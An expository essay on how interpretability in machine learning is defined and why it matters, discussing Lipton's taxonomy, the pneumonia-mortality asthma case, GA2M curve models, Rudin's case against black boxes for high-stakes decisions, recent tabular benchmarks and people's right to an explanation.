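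A local explanation describes how a model behaves near a single case. A saliency map marks the parts of an image where a small change would most affect the output. Another method, by Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a sparse linear model to the black box's behaviour around one case. Using this method on a rejected applicant, the lender might find that late payments mattered most for people with very similar records. Lipton cautioned that a local explanation may not hold even a short distance away, since moving one pixel can produce a very different saliency map. If the model being explained is itself linear, its weights apply to every case.

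Explanation by example means showing which known cases most resemble the new one, according to the features the model has learned. Doctors do something similar when they cite case studies to support a treatment.

Lipton complained that researchers working on text and visualisation considered the form and appeal of explanations but had no rigorous standard for judging whether the explanations were correct. Transparency has the advantage that a person can check it by looking at the model.

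### Linear models against neural networks

These distinctions let Lipton dispute a common belief, that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. The answer depends on the definition, as four models of loan repayment show:

| Model | One prediction by hand | Whole model | Plain meaning of parts | Guaranteed unique solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 3 plain inputs | 3 multiplications | 4 numbers | Yes, relative to the other inputs | Yes |
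| Linear, 1 million engineered inputs | 1 million multiplications | About 1 million numbers | No | Yes, with a suitable penalty |
| Decision tree of depth 20, plain inputs | 20 comparisons | 1,048,575 questions | Yes | Not with usual methods |
| Neural network, 3 plain inputs | 10,400 multiplications | 10,601 numbers | Inputs only | No |

The small linear model does well on every test, which is presumably why the belief is so popular. The large linear model keeps only the guarantee about training. It takes about a hundred times as many multiplications as the network, and its inputs mean less to a person.

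This comparison could be called unfair, because a linear model is simpler than a network with hidden layers when both receive the same inputs. Lipton would reply that equally accurate models rarely use the same inputs. Deep networks tend to work on raw or lightly processed data, whereas linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to compete. In a study of medical records, Lipton and two colleagues found that linear models could approach a neural network's accuracy only by giving up decomposability. The disagreement is therefore about whether to compare models with the same inputs or models with the same accuracy. A lender choosing a model to use would probably care more about accuracy, which favours Lipton's comparison, but only on problems where the linear model needs the extra engineering.

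Neural networks also have an advantage for some post-hoc explanations, because they learn rich internal representations that people can visualise or use to find similar cases. Lipton granted that linear models had a better record in the study of the natural world, but knew of no theoretical reason why this had to be.

### Complete, safe or mechanistic

Other researchers made distinctions that fit less neatly into Lipton's scheme. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, judged explanations on two scales. An explanation is interpretable if a person can understand it, and complete if it describes the system accurately. It becomes more complete as it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. (This has nothing to do with the incompleteness that Doshi-Velez and Kim described, which was a gap in the statement of the problem.)

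The more complete an explanation is, the less interpretable it tends to be. ResNet, a widely used image classifier, has about 50 million parameters and performs about 10 billion operations to classify one image. A list of all of them would be a complete explanation, but no one could understand it. Kim told Quanta Magazine that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, considered neural networks already very interpretable because anyone can look up the numbers at every node. In Gilpin and colleagues' terms, LeCun was describing completeness. Kim answered that people think in concepts, such as a dog with puffy hair, not in pixel values.

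Calling the list of operations perfectly complete is odd if completeness means helping people to anticipate behaviour, since nobody could anticipate much from 50 million numbers without running them on a computer. Still, the distinction identifies a real danger, which is that a simplified description can increase users' trust when they cannot understand its limits. Gilpin and colleagues thought it unethical to increase trust this way. They wanted systems to offer explanations ranging from simple to detailed, and researchers to evaluate a method over that whole range.

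In the same interview, Kim set a more modest goal. Kim distinguished interpretability for science, which means investigating a network in full detail, from interpretability for responsible AI, which requires only that people understand enough to use a tool safely. Kim would rather cut down a tree with a chainsaw and its manual than spend five hours with a handsaw, even though the handsaw is easier to understand. This is sensible for the user, but someone who understood chainsaws had to write the manual. With a neural network, someone first has to discover what the manual should warn about, and that may take much more understanding than the user needs.

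Mechanistic interpretability is closer to Kim's first branch. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term in 2020 to distinguish the study of a network's internal workings from saliency maps. A 2021 definition compared the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The work has features of both of Lipton's categories. Researchers do it after training, as with a post-hoc explanation, but their aim is transparency, an understanding of how the model works. If they succeed, an opaque model can become transparent without anyone changing it. Lipton had already conceded that the distinction between the two categories was not absolute.

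The newer term soon became vague too. Saphra and Wiegreffe found four uses of it. The narrowest covers only research that finds what inside a network causes some part of its behaviour. The other three cover any study of a network's internals, anything a particular community of researchers produces, and interpretability research in general.

Some researchers have tried to tighten the definition. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions, which *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) restates. An explanation must concern the network itself and not the system around it, refer to things that exist inside the network, trace a continuous chain of causes, and make predictions that tests could prove wrong. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues require only that researchers study the internals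 and support causal claims by intervening on them. They add that changing a behaviour this way is much weaker evidence than identifying the mechanism behind it.

### Whether the definitions have settled

Ten years after Lipton's paper, the field still has no agreed definition of interpretability. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some researchers distinguish interpretability from explainability while others use the words interchangeably. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports the same confusion in interviews with people in industry and academia. One interviewee wanted firm definitions for systems that affect people's lives, so that developers could be sure they were building them correctly.

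People who distinguish "explainable" from "interpretable" can mean opposite things by them. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used "explainability" for the mechanisms of a system, or how it reached a decision, and "interpretability" for the meaning of its output, or why it reached that decision. In *Position* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues use "explainable" for post-hoc methods and "interpretable" for models designed so that people can read their logic. By their definition, the lender's small linear model is interpretable because its mechanism is open, which is NIST's reason for calling a system explainable. NIST is now revising its framework.

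Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to answer 20 questions about each of 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 22. That suggests an error rate of about 12%, as large as the 11% figure, so the exact share is doubtful, but formal definitions are very probably rare.

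Standards bodies and particular fields have meanwhile developed their own approaches. ISO/IEC (2025), two international standards organisations working together, published a technical specification on explainability and interpretability that September. It sets out the aims of ten kinds of stakeholder, from developers and auditors to the people a system affects, and treats post-hoc methods separately from inherently interpretable components. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of AI that analyses tissue samples, defines seven terms for its own use.

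Others are still looking for a single mathematical definition. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) calls a model interpretable if its user, given the same inputs, reaches the same results as the model. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) build on this idea in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*. A model meets their first condition if running it and translating its answer into the user's terms always gives the same result as translating the inputs into the user's terms and letting the user predict the answer.

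Checking this for every input is usually hopeless, because even black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels come in 2^100 versions, or about 10^30. Barbiero and colleagues therefore add three more conditions:

- The model should keep only the information that matters for the task.
- Its concepts should mean what they mean to the user, so that "red" in the model is what a person would call red.
- Its structure should be one that the user can reason about.

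The second of these rules out decision trees on raw pixels. Barbiero and colleagues illustrate the last with a model that has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and whose output depends on whether exactly one of them is 1. A student who can think only in weighted sums can't reproduce the model's behaviour, because no pair of weights produces it. A researcher who can also add a correction for the case where both inputs are 1 can reproduce it, so the model is interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

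This makes precise the old idea that interpretability depends on the audience, and it improves on "you'll know it when you see it". But the theory takes as given the set of models that a user can reason about, and mathematics alone can't determine that set for actual loan officers or doctors. Barbiero and colleagues also present the sufficiency of their four conditions as a hypothesis. They reject machine learning researcher Kevin Murphy's 2023 claim that no universal mathematical definition of interpretability exists or ever will. Nobody has yet shown Murphy wrong, and *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) still describes the formal conditions for interpretability as an open question.

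### Whether the vagueness makes the case empty

This lack of agreement supports a serious objection. If "interpretable" has no fixed meaning, then the demand that models be interpretable before hospitals and courts depend on them is too vague for any evidence to count for or against it. Lipton came close to this view when he wrote that, without a definition of the term, claims about interpretability may have a "quasi-scientific character".

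But Lipton concluded that researchers should define interpretability each time they claim it, not abandon the subject. They can then show directly that a model is transparent in the stated sense. Anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation should state its purpose and give evidence that it succeeds.

This is a good defence of particular claims. The claim that a loan officer can work out any applicant's score in two minutes is clear and testable, whatever other people mean by "interpretable". A lender can also check its model against one definition of fairness even though other definitions conflict with it.

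The defence is weaker for the general case, because evidence about one kind of interpretability doesn't support a claim about another. A lender could truthfully call its model interpretable because training reaches a unique solution, while an applicant takes the word to mean that someone can explain a rejection. The argument from incompleteness applies only to kinds of understanding that help people notice when a model optimises the wrong objective. Algorithmic transparency doesn't help with this. Following one applicant through the tree of depth 20 might expose a bad reason for that decision, but would leave more than a million questions unread. Decomposability seems the best candidate, since a reader who knows enough to be suspicious can look for a weight that makes no sense.

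The definitions may also matter less than the results. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, and 26 said the methods had helped moderately or significantly. However, 15 of the 34 said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, and people who liked the methods may have been more willing to answer. Deep learning also advanced before anyone had a good theory of it, but its researchers could see from test scores whether a new method was better. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explanation research has no such clear signal, so it can't postpone its definitions as safely.

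They give counterfactual explanations as an example of a well-defined goal. These explanations identify the smallest change to a case that would change the decision. Suppose the lender approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. The applicant whose chance was 31% could reach 50% with one fewer late payment, by cutting the debt ratio from 0.5 to 0.1, or by doubling an income of 40,000, and anyone can confirm this by running the model again. Even with this goal, someone has to decide which of those changes is the smallest.

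## The pneumonia model and the case for transparent models

The argument about test scores needs support from cases in which someone read a model and found a danger that its score did not show. The example advocates cite most often dates from the 1990s, when researchers in Pittsburgh built models to predict which pneumonia patients would die.

### Predicting deaths from pneumonia

Pneumonia led to more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987. Some of those patients could have recovered at home, more cheaply and comfortably, if doctors had known which ones were at low risk. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues compared eight methods of identifying low-risk patients, including logistic regression, a rule learner and a small neural network with about 600 weights. They used the records of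 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals, with up to 46 facts about each patient, such as age, temperature, blood tests and whether the patient had asthma. They trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

A doctor who sends patients home needs a model that is almost never wrong when it predicts survival. Cooper and colleagues therefore used each model to select the 10% of test patients with the lowest predicted risk of death, then the lowest 20%, and so on up to 60%, and counted how many of the selected patients had died. When about 30% of patients were selected, fewer than 1.5% of those selected had died, for every model. At every level, the eight models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other.

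Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, described the rule learner in more detail. Among the patients, 1,091 in the training set and 451 in the test set had died, or about 11% overall. One of the program's rules put patients under 23 with enough oxygen in their blood at low risk. The project's doctors wanted no more than about 1% of the low-risk group to die, so the researchers made the program treat a death in that group as a much worse mistake than an unnecessary admission. When a death counted 30 times as much, the rules put 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients in the low-risk group. Fifteen of them had died, which met the doctors' target.

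### The asthma rule

Two decades later, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reported that the rule learner had also learned from one of the pneumonia datasets that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

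The researchers concluded that the neural network must have learned that asthma lowered the risk. They could have fixed this by, for example, removing asthma from the inputs or retraining the network without asthmatic patients. But they worried because they couldn't tell what else the network had learned. If pregnant women also received especially aggressive treatment, it might have learned to send them home too. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but anyone could find and change its asthma weight.

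The evidence for this story is uneven. Neither of the two papers from the 1990s mentions the asthma rule, so the account depends on a 2015 paper by Caruana, a member of the original team, and his coauthors. They found the pattern again in the same records with a new method, which is good evidence that it exists. However, they don't report how many asthmatic patients went to intensive care or how many died. They also inferred that the network had learned the pattern. The team could have checked this by changing "asthma" from yes to no in some records and seeing whether the predicted risk rose, but this test only works for faults that somebody already suspects.

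The team knew about the underlying problem. All 14,199 patients had been in hospital, and Cooper and colleagues (1997) wrote that using the models to send people home required assuming that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Partly for this reason, they thought the models would eventually need a trial with real doctors. From the rule, they learned of a particular group of patients for whom the assumption was probably false.

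### How a correct pattern becomes deadly

Some invented numbers show the danger. Suppose a hospital has treated 10,000 pneumonia patients:

| Patients (invented) | Number | Died in hospital care |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases without asthma | 4,000 | 80 (2%) |
| Patients with asthma | 1,000 | 50 (5%) |
| Severe cases without asthma | 5,000 | 900 (18%) |

A model trained on these records would correctly predict risks of 2%, 5% and 18%. If the hospital used it to select the safest half of the patients, that half would consist of the mild cases and the asthmatic patients. In the records, 130 of those 5,000 people died, an error rate of 2.6%. This would look respectable, since the real neural network had an error rate of about 2.1% when used to select half the patients.

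Now suppose the hospital sends all 5,000 home. The mild cases do just as well there, but 25% of the asthmatic patients die without intensive care. Their deaths rise from 50 to 250, and the total for the group rises from 130 to 330. The model described past patients accurately, but using it took away the intensive care that had kept the asthmatic patients' death rate low.

Correcting the model would lower its test score. A common score is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The invented model scores 0.71 on the hospital's records. If a doctor raises the predicted risk for asthmatic patients to 25%, the score falls to 0.64, because most of those patients survived in the records. Anyone choosing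 between the two versions by score would therefore pick the uncorrected one, which could lead to the deaths of asthmatic patients.

### How much accuracy the team gave up

On the 14,199 patients, the neural network's AUC was about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's, although people usually say doctors turned down a much more accurate model. Caruana and colleagues report a larger gap on one dataset, where the neural network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77.

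The larger gap comes from *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which used a second group of 2,287 patients to predict death, severe complications or certain emergencies that required intensive care. On 686 test patients, 79 of whom had such an outcome, the network scored 0.863 and logistic regression scored 0.774. But logistic regression had scored 0.829 when the researchers trained it on 800 patients instead of 1,601, and they suspected that how they chose its inputs had made it worse.

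A set of 35 rules scored an AUC of 0.851 on the same patients, 0.012 below the network, and the difference was not statistically significant. The network was an average of ten networks with 15,104 weights each, so a doctor could have read 35 rules instead of about 151,000 weights. The story is good evidence that reading a model can expose a danger, but weak evidence that the team gave up much accuracy to use a model it could read.

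### A model made of curves

Caruana and colleagues wanted a model that doctors could read and correct but that would match the accuracy of opaque ones. They used a generalized additive model with pairwise terms, or GA2M:

g(E[y]) = b + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the probability of death, p. The function g turns p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The constant b sets the baseline. Each fᵢ is a curve that shows how one input, such as age, raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for two inputs together. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms. A curve can show that very low and very high temperatures are both dangerous, which a straight line can't.

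The fitting works roughly as follows:

1. The algorithm fits a small decision tree that can ask only about one input, and uses it to correct a little of the model's error.
2. It does the same for the next input and keeps cycling through all 46. Adding up all the trees for age gives the curve for age.
3. It freezes the curves and ranks the 1,035 possible pairs of inputs by how well each could explain the remaining error.
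4. It adds the best pairs and fits them in the same way. Trials on held-back training data settled on ten pairs, for a total of 56 terms.

The researchers refitted the model on 100 random resamples of the patients and averaged the results. The variation between resamples gave them error bars for each curve. They also shifted each term so that its average over the training patients was zero.

A reader can therefore treat values above zero as raising the risk and values below zero as lowering it. Log-odds of −2.2 correspond to a risk of 10%, close to the average in the data. The curve for age is at −0.27 for patients under 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. If a patient's other terms cancel out, the risk is about 8% at 40 and 14% at 86. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1 to the log-odds, which would raise the 86-year-old's risk to about 30% or more.

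The pairs appear as coloured maps. The map for age and cancer shows that among patients with cancer, the added risk is highest for the youngest, perhaps because childhood cancers differ from those that people develop later. Among patients without cancer, the added risk rises with age.

The new model also learned that asthma lowered the risk. A doctor can delete that term, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing any other term. Deleting a term doesn't bias the overall predictions, because each term averages zero.

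Choosing the right correction is harder, because the records contain no asthmatic patients who stayed at home and so don't show how high the risk should be. Deleting the term sets asthma's effect to zero, although asthma is dangerous. Part of the misleading pattern may also remain in related inputs, such as wheezing. In a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana advised keeping suspicious inputs during training and editing their terms afterwards. If someone removes asthma before training, the wheezing term may absorb some of its effect, with no asthma term to reveal the problem.

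Caruana also pointed out in the talk that the unedited model is right for a health insurer, which wants to know how many patients will die under the usual treatment. The same curve can therefore be correct for one user and dangerous for another, and examining the model alone would not show this.

### Other faults that the curves exposed

Caruana and colleagues found two more terms that resembled the asthma one. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Patients with these histories may have died less often because they had received earlier or more aggressive care.

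The heart rate curve had an odd shape because of how the rates were recorded, not because of treatment. The records gave a heart rate of zero for 91% of the patients, and no recorded rate fell between 40 and 120. Zero was the code for a normal or missing rate. If a hospital entered a normal rate of 80, its prediction would therefore rely on a part of the curve with no training data. The test score couldn't reveal this fault because the test records used the same code.

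Other patterns were harder to explain. The risk jumped at 67, perhaps because retirement had changed people's insurance or habits, and again at 86, perhaps because doctors treated very old patients differently. It also fell after 100, but the data included so few patients of that age that the researchers attributed the drop to chance.

The researchers recommended investigating the terms for lung disease and chest pain before changing them. Doctors notice a curve because it contradicts what they believe, but a real discovery would also do that. If they corrected everything that surprised them, they could never learn anything new from the model.

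### Accuracy beside opaque models

Caruana and colleagues tested how well the method predicted pneumonia deaths and, in a much larger problem, which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They trained the readmission models on 195,901 patients and tested them on 100,823 from the following year. The table gives the AUC. Random forests and LogitBoost both combine many decision trees and are hard to read.

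| Method | Pneumonia deaths | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model with pairs (GA2M) | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Additive model, curves only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |

The GA2M came first on one problem and was 0.0002 behind the top model on the other. The table leaves out the neural network from the 1990s, even though it was the model the team had turned down. If it really led logistic regression by 0.02, the network would have scored about 0.86 on the pneumonia patients, roughly the same as the GA2M.

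Part of the GA2M's advantage over logistic regression came from how the data was prepared. Medical experts had divided age and other measurements into bands for logistic regression, while the GA2M fitted its own curves. When the researchers gave the GA2M the same bands, its AUC fell by about 0.01, which was most of its lead.

The readmission model is also much harder to read than the pneumonia model. It has 4,456 terms, so a doctor who spent a minute on each would need 74 hours. The researchers listed the terms that mattered most for individual patients. For one patient, the model predicted a 93% chance of returning, mainly because of 40 earlier hospital stays, 19 of them in the past year. Such a list explains one prediction well, but a doctor could still miss a term like the one for asthma among the thousands of others. By Lipton's definitions, the model is decomposable but not simulatable.

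### Rudin and the supposed trade-off

Caruana and colleagues still described a trade-off between accuracy and intelligibility, though their method reduced it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, called it a myth that such a trade-off necessarily exists.

The claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and income. Rudin argued that on such data, complex models often don't differ significantly from much simpler ones, and that researchers who believe otherwise never try to build the simpler ones. To show how little evidence supports their belief, Rudin reproduced a chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain. The chart has no units and isn't based on data.

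Rudin's own experience suggested that readability could even improve accuracy. One project predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid from data that included accounting records from the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team improved its predictions much more by interpreting the results, finding errors in the data and processing it again. Comparisons of algorithms on a fixed dataset leave out this benefit.

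Rudin's best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict whether people will offend again. It takes more than 130 factors into account. Rudin compared it with a rule list, which is a series of if-then rules that a person applies in order until one fits:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
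- Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS. It looks like something a person might jot down, but it came from CORELS, an algorithm that Rudin helped to develop. CORELS searches for the list with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

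The number λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01 and there are 10,000 training cases, a fourth rule has to correct at least 100 more mistakes to be worth adding. Older methods add rules one at a time and may end up with 200 conditions when five would be enough. CORELS instead uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of the possible lists, and it found the best one for the Florida data in under a minute.

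A short list is also less likely to contain clerical mistakes. If people who fill in the COMPAS survey get 1% of the entries wrong, the chance that a survey with 130 entries contains at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73%.

COMPAS is nevertheless a poor test of the trade-off. As Rudin acknowledged, experts designed it without any standard machine learning algorithm, and its documentation suggests that people could understand it if the company published it. The comparison shows that secrecy did not make COMPAS more accurate, but it doesn't show that complexity never improves accuracy. Rudin also cited two studies that compared learned models and found that standard and interpretable methods predicted reoffending about equally well. These studies are better evidence, though their results may partly reflect how hard it is to predict reoffending from such records by any method.

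A readable model can still be objectionable. The first rule in the rule list predicts that any 19-year-old man will be arrested, even if he has no earlier offences. But a defence lawyer can see this at a glance and argue against it.

### The 2018 credit-data challenge

In 2018, FICO and several partners ran a competition on explainable machine learning using a real credit dataset. Rudin and Radin (2019) recall in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI* that entrants were supposed to build a complicated black box and then explain it. A team from Duke, which included Rudin, submitted a model that needed no separate explanation.

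*An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) describes the team's model. The data had 23 features, each already meaningful to people, so an algorithm did not have to find a better way to represent them. The team expected most algorithms to do almost equally well on such data, so it built a two-layer additive model, which resembles the traditional practice of scoring related groups of inputs before combining them into an overall score.

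According to Rudin, the interpretable models performed no worse than the black boxes, and the Duke team won the FICO Recognition Prize. The main award went to the team that scored highest on a different kind of evaluation, which measured how useful the explanations were to a data scientist who could not see the model's prediction, and how long that person took to go through them. FICO concluded that complex algorithms can also be explainable, while Rudin concluded that they had been unnecessary. The competition can support both views, but Rudin's matters more to a lender choosing a model. If a readable model predicts defaults equally well, the lender has little reason to buy a black box and an explanation of it.

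One dataset can't show how often this happens. Credit data are also a favourable case, because lenders have spent decades working out which facts about borrowers to record.

### Why many equally accurate models may exist

Rudin also offered a general reason to expect readable models to be accurate, based on what statisticians call a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. It is the set of all models whose accuracy comes close to that of the best one. The argument has three steps:

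1. A finite dataset often lets many different models reach nearly the same accuracy.
2. If the set of such models is large and varied, it probably contains some that a person can understand.
3. So a model that is both accurate and understandable probably exists.

The pneumonia study illustrates the first step. Cooper and colleagues (1997) estimated that they would need an average of 450,665 patients, more than 30 times as many as they had, to establish a difference in error rate between logistic regression and another model.

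The choice among these models would affect which patients a hospital sent home. When five of them were each used to select the 40% of test patients with the lowest predicted risk, 53 patients who had died were on at least one list. Only 7 of those 53 were on all five lists, and 21 were on just one. A hospital could choose the most readable of the five without an obvious loss of accuracy. If accuracy can't settle the choice, it seems sensible to choose a model whose reasons a doctor can examine.

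The second step is weaker. A large set of accurate models may contain a simple one, but this isn't guaranteed, and Rudin presented it as a suspicion supported by experience. Even if one exists, finding it can be computationally hard. It also takes experts who know the field, and Rudin admitted that many organisations lack them. Rudin thought the extra effort was worthwhile for high-stakes decisions, where the harm from a flawed model outweighs the analyst's time.

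### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly support Rudin on tabular data, provided the readable model is good. Several test the explainable boosting machine, a widely used version of the GA2M.

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compares the explainable boosting machine, a readable model, with nine others on health survey data. The explainable boosting machine had an AUC of 0.8430. Two tree ensembles, XGBoost and CatBoost, had AUCs of 0.8430 and 0.8439, and a neural network had 0.8432. TabICL, a large model trained in advance to handle tables, had the highest AUC, 0.8440. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat differences under 0.005 as unimportant, and no other model beat the explainable boosting machine by more than that. The explainable boosting machine also made predictions for 88,413 people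 in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL needed more than 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

*XNNTab* (2025) found larger gaps because it used simpler readable models. It compares methods on seven datasets by F1 score, which reaches its maximum of 1 when a model finds every case in each class without false alarms. The better of logistic regression and a single decision tree came within 0.015 of XGBoost on two datasets, but trailed it by 0.098 on a third and 0.190 on a fourth. The researchers' own method, a neural network designed to be fully interpretable, reduced those last two gaps to 0.064 and 0.004. The comparison did not include an explainable boosting machine.

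In *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025), explainable boosting machines again did well among the readable models. The best readable model was the researchers' own additive version of a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. It predicted about as well as its opaque counterpart. In both this study and the previous one, the researchers were testing their own method, so the results are likely somewhat optimistic.

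Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, were usually best at predicting numbers. No method was reliably better than the others at sorting cases into two classes, as in predicting death or default. The properties of a dataset gave little guidance about which method to choose for these two-class tasks, so a hospital or lender would have to try several. Methods that aimed for very compact models took much longer to train, which Billa and colleagues call an "interpretability tax".

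How much accuracy a transparent model loses seems to depend on what kind of transparency people want. Billa and colleagues class explainable boosting machines as decomposable (every part has a readable meaning) and single decision trees as simulatable (a person can work through the whole model by hand). On tabular data, requiring only that a model be decomposable usually reduces accuracy very little. Requiring that it be simulatable sometimes makes no difference to accuracy, as with the rule list for reoffending, and sometimes reduces it a lot.

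### Images and language

All of these results depend on inputs that are individually meaningful, unlike the pixels in an image. A short list of rules about pixels would therefore be inaccurate and hard to understand. Rudin accepted that deep learning had greatly improved accuracy on images and that interpretability was much harder to define for them.

Rudin's answer was to build some interpretability into the network. Her colleagues, including Chen and Li, had added a layer that compares parts of a new image with typical parts of the training images. To identify a clay-coloured sparrow, the network compares the bird's head, throat and feathers with those of sparrows in the training images, and adds up the similarities. These comparisons are part of the calculation rather than an explanation produced afterwards. The networks with this layer were about as accurate as the networks they were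 adapted from.

This is an improvement, but it is less transparent than a curve for age. The network still uses many opaque layers to compute how similar two patches are. A person can see that it matched one throat to another, but not whether it relied on colour, texture or lighting.

Language presents a similar difficulty. Suppose a hospital wants to predict risk from doctors' notes using an additive model that receives a count of each word. The notes "no asthma, has fever" and "no fever, has asthma" contain the same words, so the model must give both patients the same risk, even if it has terms for pairs of words. A model that tracks word order can distinguish the notes, but the most capable such models are large neural networks, and no transparent model performs nearly as well on general language tasks. The case against the trade-off is therefore strong for the lender's table of borrowers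 but much weaker for the kinds of data on which deep learning has made the most progress.

### What patients might lose

Lipton warned that developing transparent models to win doctors' trust in the short term might conflict with the longer-term goal of improving health care. In a hypothetical case where an opaque model found 95 of every 100 tumours and the best transparent one found 85, a rule against opaque models would mean missing ten more tumours in every 100. Anyone who wants to forbid opaque models has to say what should happen in such a case.

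The pneumonia project shows why the loss is hard to measure. Cooper and colleagues (2005) estimated that following the neural network's advice would have reduced admissions from 406 to 292 among their 686 test patients. Following it in emergency departments across the United States would have saved about $1.5 billion a year in 1994 dollars. They therefore argued that even small improvements in prediction were worth pursuing.

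But 132 of the 394 patients whom the network would have sent home had been in hospital, and the estimate assumes that they would have done just as well at home. Cooper and colleagues stated this assumption and thought it reasonable for patients at very low risk, but the asthma rule had called it into question. Rejecting the network would also lose only its advantage over the best readable model, and the 35 rules had performed almost as well as the network.

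Rudin made two proposals for dealing with this problem. The stricter would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well, so it would sacrifice no measured accuracy. The weaker would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Lipton's worry is a good reason to prefer the weaker proposal where opaque models do better, because doctors and regulators could see how much accuracy they would lose by using an interpretable model and decide whether being able to read it was worth the loss.

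## What is owed to the person decided about

Another argument for interpretability starts from the person whose case the model decides, rather than the doctor, analyst or lender who reads the model. If an institution refuses someone a loan or keeps them in jail because of a score, it owes them reasons that they can check and dispute. Nobody can give such reasons for a black box, so institutions should not use black boxes for such decisions. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues similarly in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people who can't see why an algorithm decided against them can't challenge a decision that is unfair, discriminatory or mistaken.

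This argument applies however well a model scores on tests. A borrower whom the lender wrongly refuses gains nothing from the model being right about 90% or even 99% of other borrowers. Their claim to reasons would stand even if explanations never made a model more accurate. That claim rests partly on a moral view about what institutions owe people, which no experiment can confirm. But whether a black-box model can supply reasons is a factual question, and much of the later debate has been about that.

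### Reasons that a person can check

According to Lipton, a useful explanation should give clear reasoning based on falsifiable claims and offer a natural way to contest those claims and change the decision if they are false.

Suppose a lender uses a simpler rule than before:

score = 0.4 × income in tens of thousands − 0.6 × late payments

The lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.5. An applicant with an income of 30,000 and two late payments gets 1.2 for income and loses 1.2 for the late payments, so they score 0 and the lender refuses. An applicant who is told only that the score was too low has nothing to dispute. But if the lender says that it counted two late payments and would have approved them with one, they can check their bank statements. If one of the late payments was a clerical error, the correct score is 0.6 and the lender ought to reverse its decision.

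Lipton's second condition depends mostly on the institution. A readable model doesn't help an applicant if nobody at the lender has the authority to correct the record, but a lender with an opaque model could correct the record and run the model again. Lipton also left open how anyone could prove that an explanation was correct and not merely soothing.

A wrong fact is the easiest thing to contest. An applicant might instead object that the rule counts payments they missed while in hospital, and a defendant might object that a court's risk score penalises people for being young. They can only make these objections if they know the rule.

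### A disputed right in European law

Some of the urgency of 2016 and 2017 came from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union adopted in 2016 to apply from May 2018. Goodman and Flaxman argued in a 2016 ICML workshop paper that the GDPR would give people a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions about them. Lipton cited their paper, and Doshi-Velez and Kim pointed to the 2018 deadline.

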